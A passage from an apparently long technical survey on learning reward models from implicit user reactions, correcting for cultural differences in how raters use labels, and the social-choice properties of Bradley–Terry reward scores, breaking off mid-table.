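The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is more than ½, so indifference cannot make an item twice as likely as it was before. If the item's posterior (its probability once we know the reaction) is more than twice its prior (its probability beforehand), the user was not indifferent.

Suppose a system shows one user five items, 100 times each. The user presses "skip" 100 times, 55 times after item C and 45 times after the other four. The chance that the item shown was C is 0.2 before we know the reaction and 0.55 once we know it was a skip. Because 0.55 is more than 0.4, the method treats a skip after C as a strong reaction.

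The user did nothing on the other 400 occasions. Item C accounts for 45 of these, or 11%, and the other items account for about 22% each. All five figures are well below 0.4, so silence counts as indifference. If the user had pressed "skip" equally often after every item, the posterior would have stayed at 0.2, and the skips would have carried no information, however many there were.

The rule is cautious. Although the method assumes that this user's skips always mean the same thing, it scores a skip after one of the other four items as indifference, because the posterior is only about 0.11. Real systems also show people items they are predicted to like, so the method reweights the data as if every item had been equally likely to appear.

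### Setting the sign

A posterior of 0.55 shows that the user feels strongly about item C, but not whether they love or hate it. The first version of the method had only two states, satisfied and not satisfied, and treated every strong reaction as satisfaction. The later version has three states and needs one definitely negative signal, most obviously a dislike button. Satisfied users must never send this signal, and dissatisfied users must send it at least sometimes.

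Let s be the share of strong negative reactions in which the user presses "dislike". The developer has to choose a value for s. The estimated reward is then

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the posterior is at most twice the prior} \\ -1/s & \text{if it is higher and the user pressed "dislike"} \\ 1 & \text{if it is higher and the user did not} \end{cases}$$

Suppose s = 0.2 and dissatisfied users otherwise press "skip". Of 100 strong negative reactions, 20 are dislikes that count −5 each, and 80 are skips that count +1. The total is −20, so the policy learns to avoid the items that cause them. If each dislike had counted only −1, the total would have been +60, and the policy would have learned to favour those items.

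The correction gets the sign right on average but gives strong negative reactions too little weight. They count −0.2 on average and positive ones count +1, so an item that annoyed a user four times and pleased them once would still have a positive total of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. To score such items negatively, a developer would need a larger penalty or a signal that dissatisfied users send more often.

### Tests of the personalised method

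Maghakian and colleagues first checked whether the method could separate people with opposite habits. They simulated 100 users who reacted to a system's guesses with 100 different words. Half of the users used 50 of the words for right guesses and the other 50 for wrong ones, and the rest did the reverse. The method sorted the users and the words into the correct two groups. Unlike the Dawid–Skene model, it does not need several people to judge the same item.

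In a second simulation, each user had fixed opinions about the items and a fixed way of expressing them. Dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" 20% of the time and "skip" 80%. The two-state method swung between pleasing and annoying people, because both produced strong reactions. The three-state method soon learned to please them. It still worked when dislikes were rarer, though it needed more data.

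The third test used posts that five American news organisations published on Facebook in 2016. The researchers simulated readers of each outlet and compared the three-state method, with "angry" as the definitely negative signal, with two policies modelled on Facebook's own. One policy maximised emoji reactions and favoured posts that dissatisfied readers of CBS News and CNN. The other maximised comments, which Facebook promoted in a later formula, and favoured posts that dissatisfied readers of ABC News, Fox News and the New York Times. Only the three-state method consistently chose posts that all five groups liked.

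The result depends on how the simulation defined liking. The researchers had no record of whether readers were satisfied, so they inferred it partly from the total reactions to each post. The simulation also assumed that satisfied readers never react with "angry", though real readers of the polluted river story might. The test shows that fixed weights can fail some groups while serving others, but it can't show that the method interprets real anger correctly.

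The last test used millions of interactions from a service that recommends images to hundreds of millions of people, who could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The existing system used a reward formula that engineers had tuned by hand. The table shows each version's results relative to that system, with 95% intervals in brackets. A value of 1 means no change.

| Version | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
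|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) | 1.34 (1.14–1.56) |
| Three states | 1.07 (1.00–1.15) | 1.03 (0.99–1.05) | 1.07 (0.75–1.27) |

The two-state version increased dislikes by about a third and reduced likes, as we would expect if it treated strong dislike as satisfaction. The three-state version showed no statistically significant difference from the existing system, so the intervals don't support the claim in the paper's closing discussion that it did better. Matching the existing system is still useful, because engineers had refined that system's formula by trial and error, while the method learned its own. In a separate comparison, the method also produced fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks than a policy trained to maximise clicks.

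### Assumptions and later extensions

The assumption that a user reacts in the same way to all content is hard to defend for chatbots. The same person may copy every good piece of code but never copy a good joke. ImplicitRM can handle this case because it lets the chance of copying vary with the response, but it only works if copying is already known to signal approval. The personalised method can learn that a skip means disapproval from one user and approval from another, but only if each user's habits stay the same across topics. Maghakian and colleagues say that learning is intractable if reactions can depend on the user and the content in any way.

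Another difficulty is that people are indifferent to most images they scroll past in a feed, while someone who has asked a chatbot a question usually cares about the answer. The method could still work if the system chose among several candidate responses and the user was indifferent to most of them, but it would then have to show people some poor responses to learn.

The original personalised method also had no proof that it would learn. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) supplies one for the case of two states. The proof limits regret, the total reward a system loses compared with the best possible policy. Over T rounds, regret grows no faster than T to the power ⅔, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. With 1,000 times as many rounds, the bound on the average loss is about a tenth as large.

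Their main change was to replace the sharp threshold with a ramp. With a cut-off at 0.4, a small error that moves an estimated posterior from 0.41 to 0.39 changes the reward from 1 to 0. In the five-item example, if the skips meant satisfaction, the new rule would give a reward of 0 for posteriors up to 0.40 and 1 from 0.55 upwards, rising linearly in between, so a posterior of 0.475 would give a reward of 0.5.

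They tested both rules on recognising handwritten digits. After a right answer, the system saw an image of the next digit up, and after a wrong answer, the next digit down. The better of their two algorithms reached 90.3% accuracy with the ramp and 89.4% with the sharp threshold. The paper calls this a clear margin, but there were only four runs, and results varied by about four percentage points between them.

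They also applied the method to chatbot answers. For each of 20,000 questions, a large language model wrote one good answer and a much smaller one wrote four bad answers. The system chose an answer, received a written reaction, and learned to choose better answers without being given the correct choice. But the reactions also came from a language model, which was instructed to sound satisfied or unsatisfied, so they were probably much easier to interpret than real users' comments or silence.

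The same four researchers extended the method to longer interactions in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026). For example, a chatbot may ask a clarifying question, look something up and then answer, while the user reacts only once, at the end. The algorithm first learns how to reach each possible final situation often enough to study it. It then trains the classifier separately for each situation and uses the decoded rewards to improve the whole sequence of steps.

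Unlike in the single-step version, a longer conversation may go so badly that every possible last answer is equally useless. The user's reaction then doesn't help to identify which answer was given, and the posterior stays at the prior, as it would if every answer were equally good. The algorithm can detect that the answers are equivalent but can't tell whether they are all good or all useless, so the developer has to set the value of such a situation in advance, for example 0 for a conversation that ends in "I don't know".

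The regret bound is weaker here, growing as T to the power ¾, because the system has to explore more. In a small simulated task where the sign of the feedback was reversed in 30% of interactions, the policy approached an average reward of 0.7, when the best possible was 0.729. In about 3,700 two-step dialogues for booking restaurants and films, it reached 0.95 out of 1. The researchers built that test from existing dialogues and had a language model write the wrong choices. Each booking therefore had a known right answer, unlike most requests to a chatbot.

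## Labels that people in different cultures use differently

Raters in two countries may label a response differently because they value different things or because they use the labels differently. A developer who mistakes a difference in values for a difference in label use will erase a real disagreement, and one who makes the opposite mistake will train the policy on a disagreement that doesn't exist.

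### Response style and measurement invariance

A response style is a person's or group's habit in using a scale, apart from what they think of the item. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, and others give top marks freely. A simple model of a group's average rating is

$$m_{gi} = a_g + b_g\,\theta_{gi}$$

Here m is group g's average rating of item i, and θ is the group's average opinion of it. The response style sets a, which moves all the group's ratings up or down, and b, which spreads them out or squeezes them together.

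Survey researchers say that a question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. In this model, that requires a and b to be equal across groups. If only b is equal, we can compare the gap between two items across groups, but not the groups' ratings of a single item. If "rude" suggests a breach of etiquette to one group and a deliberate insult to the other, adjusting a and b will not make their ratings comparable, because the groups are answering different questions.

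Comparisons avoid part of this problem. Someone who rates everything a point lower still prefers the same response, so a cancels out. But b still affects how strong a preference looks. In the household budget example, if "much better" in country Y means only what "slightly better" means in X, and the other answers stay the same, the mean answer moves from −0.6 to +0.1 and the blunt response A wins. Raters in Y still prefer the polite response B by 35 to 15, which a difference in how people express strength can't explain.

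### Correcting with a shared reference item

Ratings need a different correction. Suppose group X rates a response 4.6 out of 5 on average and group Y rates it 3.9, so X seems to like it more. Both groups also rate a second response, which serves as the reference.

| Group | Response | Reference | Response minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4.6 | 4.8 | −0.2 |
| Y | 3.9 | 3.8 | +0.1 |

Group X thinks the response is slightly worse than the reference, and group Y thinks it is slightly better. If both groups think equally well of the reference, the order reverses and Y likes the response more.

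That assumption is the weak point. X rates the reference 1.0 higher than Y does. Suppose that g of this gap is a real difference of opinion and the rest, 1 − g, is habit. X's real lead on the response is then

$$0.7 - (1 - g) = g - 0.3$$

The reversal therefore holds only if less than 0.3 of the gap on the reference is real.

The correction also assumes that each group rates both items with the same habits and that a step on the scale is equally large in each group. Unequal steps can't undo the reversal here, because X rates the response below the reference and Y rates it above. They could matter if both groups rated it on the same side of the reference. A second reference of clearly different quality would then help estimate the step size. References near the middle of the scale work best. When a reference averages 4.8 out of 5 in X, many raters there have already given it the top mark and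 can't show that they like something else more.

Small samples can also produce a reversal by chance. With 100 raters per group and a standard deviation of 1 in individual ratings, the corrected difference of 0.3 has a margin of error of 0.39 if different people rate the response and the reference. If the same people rate both and their two ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the margin falls to 0.28.

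Two groups are more likely to agree about an arithmetic mistake than about a blunt remark, which makes the mistake a safer reference. But people who mark arithmetic harshly may not judge manners harshly, so a correction based on arithmetic may not apply to manners. Using several references, some of them close in subject to the responses being judged, would show whether a group's estimated labelling habit is consistent across them.

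### Standardising within groups

As a common shortcut that needs no reference, developers subtract each group's average rating from all its ratings, and often divide by the group's standard deviation too. This removes differences in response style, but also real differences in average opinion.

Suppose a chatbot answers well in group X's language and badly in group Y's, and both groups use the scale in the same way. X's ratings average 4.2 and Y's average 3.2. Standardising each group's ratings sets both averages to zero, so the developer can no longer see that Y is getting worse answers. If both groups had also rated a shared reference at 4.0, subtracting that rating would have left X at +0.2 and Y at −0.8.

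Standardising is harmless if the developer only wants to know which responses each group likes best, but it is a mistake if the developer wants to know whether one group is less satisfied than another.

### Emoji in three languages

Reactions whose meaning is unclear within one country may be even harder to compare across languages. In *Semantics and Sentiment*, Zhou, de Souza and colleagues (2024) asked 30 native speakers each of English, Portuguese and Chinese to define ten popular emoji in one word. The most common definitions mostly matched across the three languages. A face with a sweat drop was "nervous" in English, "shame" in Portuguese and "embarrassed" in Chinese. The thumbs-up was "good", "cool" and "like" respectively, which differ slightly in meaning but all express approval.

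In a second experiment, 116 people judged whether emoji in tweets had these literal meanings or figurative ones. The odds of a literal reading differed by a factor of about 1.7 between Chinese and English speakers and 1.4 between English and Portuguese speakers. Zhou and colleagues describe only the Chinese–English difference as significant, although their p-value for English and Portuguese is 0.027, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Each group read different tweets, in its own language, so the differences could come from how people write rather than how they interpret emoji.

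Whether people read an emoji literally or figuratively was linked to the tweet's mood, and this link did not differ significantly between languages. So for these ten emoji, a developer probably learns more from the surrounding text than from the user's language. The study doesn't show whether this holds for less common emoji or other languages.

### Offensiveness ratings in 21 countries

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 English-language social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from each region rated each of the dataset's 4,554 comments.

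The distribution of ratings differed between countries, most noticeably in China, Brazil and Egypt. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether people there were more or less offended or used the labels differently. Half of the participants saw a definition of "extremely offensive", which should make their ratings at the top of the scale more comparable. The other half used their own definitions.

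Regional differences in the use of one button do seem to reflect a response style. People in North America and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the region that includes China. Native English speakers are unlikely to understand English comments less well, so it is more likely that people in some regions are more willing to admit confusion. However, everyone had to report good English to take part, which may have selected unusually confident readers outside North America and Oceania.

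Davani and colleagues also list comments on which the regions disagreed most. For example, the majority found a remark about transgender athletes offensive in four regions and not offensive in the other four. But some of these majorities may rest on only three people. If opinion on a comment were evenly split in every region, the eight majorities would still divide four against four 27% of the time by chance. An individual comment in the list is therefore weak evidence of a cultural divide. The average pattern, which is more reliable, is that regions disagreed more over comments that mention religion, gender or sexual orientation than over the rest.

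Each person in the study rated 40 comments, including five plainly inoffensive ones to check attention, and the researchers removed anyone who failed a check. These checks can't measure response style, because everyone who remained had given the expected answers. About five comments shared by all raters, ranging from mildly to strongly offensive, could have measured it while taking up about an eighth of each rater's work.

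### Preferences for AI responses

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

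The researchers ranked the models by counting how often the same person rated one above another. A person's habit of rating everything high or low doesn't affect this ranking, so differences in rankings between groups are better evidence of different preferences than differences in average scores. Compared with the overall ranking, one model was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and another was seven places higher among participants in Africa.

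Even so, culture may not explain these shifts. Participants wrote their own prompts, and people in different regions asked about different things. This also meant there was no shared item to separate people's opinions from how they used the slider. Rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, and almost any of the top ten models could come first.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, later gave the same choices to 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel advice, and picked the best of four responses. Three of the responses expressed different values. Most sets contrasted religion and tradition with secular reasoning, or economic and physical security with self-expression.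 These are two of the main ways in which answers differ in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll.

Participants picked a response rather than rating it, so they could not differ in how they used a rating scale. The researchers found large differences within each country, but the two dimensions did not explain differences between countries. They suggest this is because the prompts were everyday and non-political, whereas the World Values Survey covers topics such as God and abortion.

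The differences between people within each country are partly chance. About 14 of each person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or roughly seven per dimension if they were split equally. The researchers scored a traditional choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular one as 1, then averaged each person's choices. If someone picked among the three at random seven times, their score would have a standard deviation of 0.15 and would usually fall between 0.2 and 0.8. The evidence that the countries are similar on these prompts is stronger, because each country's average comes from thousands of people.

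### Candidate responses that are too alike

A dataset can also hide differences in values. Suppose someone writes that they are struggling with a loss. One group may want a religious reply and another a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, the groups must choose between them for other reasons, and their choices may look the same.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that this happens often. They had each of 21 language models write four responses to each prompt. On average, only 15% of these sets of four included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that put security first. When they instead told a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

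They then tested whether the change helps a model learn different preferences. They trained language models to favour one value at a time, using prompts from PRISM. The fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance with ordinary candidates, even from 21 different models, but around 70–90% of the time with deliberately varied candidates from a single model.

GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred responses in this experiment and judged the results. It agreed with hand-made labels in 86% of cases on one dimension and 78% on the other. The experiment shows that a training method can't learn a preference if the candidate responses never differ on it, but it doesn't show how well the method would learn the less consistent choices of real people.

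The researchers used varied candidate responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so their disagreements are visible.

### Native raters and native prompts

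Translated prompts and foreign raters can introduce misunderstandings, so several projects collect feedback from native speakers. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) gathered 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, on subjects such as social norms, proverbs and everyday knowledge. Native speakers rated nine models' responses for cultural appropriateness on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers trained models to prefer the highest-rated response to each question over the lowest-rated one.

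For one of them, Gemma2-9B, the average score on new questions rose from 6.49 to 6.89 in Chinese, from 5.33 to 5.84 in Arabic and from 5.09 to 5.28 in Japanese. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, hardly improved in Japanese. Guo and colleagues also report better results than with general preference datasets three to 17 times as large, which suggests that more relevant feedback can make up for a smaller dataset.

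Response style is unlikely to have distorted this training, because each training pair came from ratings of the same question within one culture. But it does matter when comparing scores between cultures. Scores of 6.89 in Chinese and 5.84 in Arabic don't show that the model knows Chinese culture better, because the questions and the rating standards may both differ.

Native raters in the CARE project agreed closely, with scores of 0.84 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But the original group had only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters, and many questions asked what is customary rather than what the rater likes. People can agree on what a custom is but disagree about its value. The high agreement is therefore weak evidence that people within these cultures share preferences.

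Native speakers also wrote the 522 Indonesian prompts in *INDOPREF* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025). Two groups of native raters scored responses for relevance and fluency, and agreed at 0.97 and 0.86. The best of the 12 models tested predicted the raters' preferences 74% of the time. Translating the judging instructions from English into Indonesian barely affected that model but lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 63%. The language of the instructions can therefore change an AI judge's verdict on the same responses. Wiyono and colleagues caution that their raters were few and came from a narrow part of the population.

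### Testing reward models for cultural awareness

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built a test of 8,576 prompts covering ten cultures, each in its own language. A reward model must pick the best of four responses, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers created the best response by giving a strong language model accurate background on the culture, and the others by giving models background that didn't match.

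The top model in their table, an AI judge, averaged 76.5%, ranging from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. The best standard reward model scored 73.0%. Models did best on safety and worst on values.

The test seems useful for choosing a reward model. When the researchers trained a policy with each of 17 reward models, the reward models' scores on the test explained over 60% of the variation in the policies' cultural performance. Scores on an older benchmark, made by translating English prompts, explained less than 10%.

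But Zhang, Chen and colleagues also found that most reward models relied more on surface features, such as an explicit mention of the culture, than on relevant cultural content. A policy trained on such a model could learn to name the user's country without giving a better answer. The test also has only one right response per prompt. That works for an idiom, but people within a country may disagree about a question of values, and the test can't give a model credit for recognising this.

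### Group inputs and separate calibration

Another remedy is to tell the model which group a rater belongs to. Davani and colleagues review earlier classifiers that take a person's age or gender as an input, or learn a separate output for each rater or group. Reward models for groups can do the same for preferences. This stops one group's labels from overriding another's, but the model doesn't separate a group's opinions from its labelling habits. If group Y uses "much better" more freely, the model treats Y's preferences as stronger.

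Separate calibration tries to pull the two apart. It applies ordinal regression to the ratings, with separate thresholds for each group:

$$P(\text{rating above } k) = \sigma(\theta_{gi} - \tau_{gk})$$

Here θ is the group's opinion of the item, and τ is the group's threshold for a rating above k. Adding 1 to all of a group's opinions and thresholds leaves every probability unchanged, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether Y likes everything less or has higher standards for each label. Shared references solve this if the developer can justify setting each reference's θ to the same value in both groups, but collecting more data without references doesn't.

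Small groups may not supply enough labels for either remedy. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) proposes collecting up to 500 comparisons from the target group and training a simple classifier on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading each response. The classifier then labels up to 50,000 more pairs for training.

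Galatolo and Beloucif grouped PRISM conversations by location and age. In models without preference training, the average activations for chosen and rejected responses clearly differed. In models trained to follow instructions and preferences, the difference was much smaller or absent. They conclude that such models may be poor judges for groups whose preferences differ from those in their training. However, their main training tests used standard preference datasets rather than data from specific cultural groups, and on one of those datasets the classifier was right only 57–62% of the time. The method would also copy a group's labelling habits, not just its opinions, so it doesn't replace calibration.

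### Variation within countries

One objection to all these remedies is that a person's country is a poor guide to their views, and the measurements largely support it. In the D3CODE data, agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 among people in the same region and from 0.09 to 0.11 across regions, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Region is therefore a weak predictor of how one person will rate a comment. The researchers deliberately chose many divisive comments, which lowers agreement both within and across regions.

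Grouping people by their answers to a questionnaire on moral values didn't reliably work better. One of six such groups had the highest internal agreement in the study, at 0.18, but another had the lowest, at 0.07.

A sample of people who live in a country may also not represent everyone there. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people from their United States sample choose one language model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the chosen model tended to suit the population as a whole slightly better than one chosen by a representative group of 100, but it suited non-white people worse.

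Small differences between countries can matter for averages. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a country's response style adds 0.2, the effect is hard to notice in any one person's answers. Averaging over 1,000 people reduces the standard error to about 0.03 but leaves the 0.2 unchanged. A developer who compares countries has to correct for this difference, but shouldn't use a country's average to guess how a particular user feels.

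When raters have labelled enough of the same reference examples, a developer can estimate how each rater uses the labels, and use country only as a starting point for raters with few answers. A rater who uses the labels differently from others in their country then has a calibration based on their own answers.

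## What a single score does with lasting disagreement

Even after a developer removes careless answers and corrects for labelling habits, raters may still disagree because they want different things. A standard reward model must nevertheless give each response a single score. That score has a precise meaning, but it can differ greatly from the average benefit to the people who gave the feedback.

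### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model. The most obvious case is the rater's identity. Another is the criterion the rater applied. For example, one public dataset from Anthropic mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both receives no indication of which is which. The term also covers circumstances, such as the day of the week, and random lapses of judgement.

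Write u(y, z) for the value of response y in context z. Each comparison takes place in a context drawn at random, and the rater picks whichever response is worth more in that context. The chance that A beats B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = P_z\big(u(A,z) > u(B,z)\big)$$

with ties counted as half. Even with unlimited data, these shares are all that a standard reward model can learn about the raters. The formula depends on which value is larger, but not on how much larger it is.

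### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

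The proof extends the calculation for a single pair, where training stops once the predicted win rate equals the actual one. With many responses, one score has to fit several pairs at once, so the rates need to match only in total. For each response y, training stops when

$$\sum_{y'} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y'} P(y \succ y')$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates that the scores predict for y, and the right side is the sum of its actual win rates. If we count each response as tying with itself, all responses face the same opponents. A response's predicted total against those opponents rises with its score, so the response with the higher actual total must have the higher score.

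Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three groups of people and three responses. The last row shows the Bradley–Terry scores that fit this population, with C fixed at zero.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average chance of beating the other two | 60% | 65% | 25% |
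| Bradley–Terry score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

B gets the highest score, even though A has more than twice B's average value and beats B 60% of the time. B scores higher because it beats C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. The scores imply that B would beat A 54% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

The Borda count also equals a response's average position in people's own rankings, so for the first group, the step from 3 to 10 counts as one place, just like the step from 2 to 3. This limits the influence of people with the most extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours responses most people find acceptable, which its critics consider a bias towards bland ones.

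### A minority with much at stake

The Borda count works badly when a few people have far more at stake than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content.

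The paper doesn't attach numbers to the benefits, so suppose that 80% of students lose 1 by reading about a grant they can't get, and 20% gain 10. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is

$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

But 80% of the comparisons favour the answer that doesn't mention the grant, so the answer that mentions it has a Bradley–Terry lead of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386. The lead would be the same if each low-income student gained 1,000. If the starting policy mentions the grant half the time, ideal policy training reduces that to 20% with β = 1 and to about one answer in a million with β = 10.

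### When the score follows average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give conditions under which the score ranks responses by average benefit. Each person's value for a response differs from that response's average. The score gives this ranking if these differences follow the same distribution for every response, are independent from one response to another, and have a distribution that satisfies a mild technical condition, as normal and uniform distributions do. Ordinary noise in people's judgements may come close to meeting these conditions. The grant case doesn't meet them, because the value of mentioning the grant varies from −1 to +10, while the value of leaving it out is 0 for everyone. Even when the conditions hold, they guarantee only the order of the scores, and policy training also depends on the gaps between them.

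Comparisons alone can't always show which case a developer is in. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average value is +1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so no method can tell them apart from comparisons, however many it gets. Any method that always gives the same answer to the same data will therefore be wrong about which option has the higher average value in at least one of the populations.

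Ratings would distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained to predict people's values directly, with the usual squared-error loss, converges to the average of those values. But the ratings would have to measure value on the same scale for everyone, which is doubtful because people have different response styles.

### Which responses people compare

A response's average chance of winning depends on its opponents. Suppose the pairs in the three-response example come from a policy that produces C with probability c. A's Borda count minus B's is then 0.1 − 0.4c, so A scores higher until C makes up more than a quarter of the policy's responses, when B overtakes it, even if nobody's opinion of A or B changes.

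Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many slightly reworded versions of the same answer. The number of versions is weak evidence of what people want, but it affects the scores. They describe a correction by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. Ten paraphrases of one answer then share roughly the weight of a single response, and adding an eleventh hardly changes any score. The correction needs a measure of similarity between responses, so someone must decide when two answers are close enough to count as the same.

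### Incentives to misreport

Under a Borda count, people can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this result from voting theory and don't test it on raters, but the three-response example shows how it would work. The 60% of raters who like A best all rank B second. If 11 of every 100 raters, all from this group, falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average win rate drops from 65% to 59.5%, and A ranks first with 60%.

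The 10% who like C best have a reason to lie in the other direction, because they prefer B to A. If they all claim to prefer B to C, B's average rises to 70%, and A's supporters need 21 people to lie instead of 11.

A hired rater who sees one pair at a time has little reason to do any of this and doesn't know how others will vote. Organised users who rate a public chatbot are a more realistic concern, since they use the product and can coordinate.

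*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's ranking. In the three-response example, this policy would give A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. The average value would be 4.64, compared with 2.8 for always giving B and 6 for always giving A. However, the rule also gives people with extreme wishes their full share of the responses.

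### Axioms for reward models

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Social choice theorists judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties that a reasonable rule should have. Researchers have applied four of these axioms to reward models.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, or Pareto optimality | If every rater prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score |
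| Majority consistency | A response that more than half of raters rank first gets the highest score |
| Condorcet consistency | A response that beats every other in a majority vote gets the highest score |
| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority votes on all pairs fit together into one ranking, the scores follow it |

The three-response example violates the last three axioms. A is the first choice of 60% of people, it beats both other responses, and the majority ranking is A, B, C, but B gets the highest score. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would fix this case. Halpern and colleagues explain that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

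Developers may have reason not to want the three majority axioms. In the grant example, 80% of students prefer leaving out the grant, so any rule that satisfies the axioms leaves it out. A developer who cares about average benefit would have to reject the axioms.

Unanimity is much harder to reject. The Borda count satisfies it, since a response that everyone prefers to another also ranks higher on average. But real reward models can't score each response independently, because the same parameters produce every score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied reward models that score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that with Bradley–Terry or almost any similar loss, such a model can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency.

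In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with an example that needs only one rater. The example has two features, and the squares of their weights must add up to 1. The rater values the first feature at 0.5 and the second at 1. The last column uses the weights that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, about 0.998 and 0.055.

| Response | Features | Value to the rater | Learned score |
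|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the model scores B higher. Weights of 0.447 and 0.894 would have ranked all three responses correctly, but with a total loss of 1.68 instead of 1.34. B and C are so alike that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss, whereas putting nearly all the weight on the first feature gives A a large lead over both. Because the weights are limited, training allocates them where they reduce the total loss most. With several raters, no explicit limit is necessary, because when raters disagree about a pair, a large lead for either response increases the loss, which restricts the weights in a similar way.

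Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail even with larger reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width. Their counterexamples use more responses as the model grows, from 8 for a polynomial of degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. The proofs don't establish how common such failures are, and complete agreement is already rare among dozens of raters. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one response is better on all of them.

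### The cost of enforcing the axioms

Ge and colleagues propose a different way of fitting the weights, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes. The method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it takes the remaining response with the best Copeland score and checks whether any set of weights could produce the ranking so far. If none could, it tries the response with the next-best score. It never puts a response above one that everyone prefers to it. Ge and colleagues prove that the result satisfies unanimity, majority consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

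The guarantee assumes that a weighted sum of the features could reproduce each rater's own ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) object in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that developers can't check this without collecting complete rankings. If no weights can satisfy all the unanimous preferences, the method returns nothing.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead let the model add a separate correction to each response's score, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A weighted score can only rank them in that order or its reverse. If the majority puts the middle response first and the weight is 1, that response needs a correction of slightly more than 1. When majority preferences form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method drops enough of them to break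 the cycle but keeps every unanimous preference.

These corrections apply only to responses that raters have already judged. To help score new ones, a second version of the method also penalises errors in the weighted score itself. The researchers tested it on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements to help groups find common ground. Five people had ranked four statements on each topic, and each test used 500 topics.

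| Preferences that the score reversed | Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
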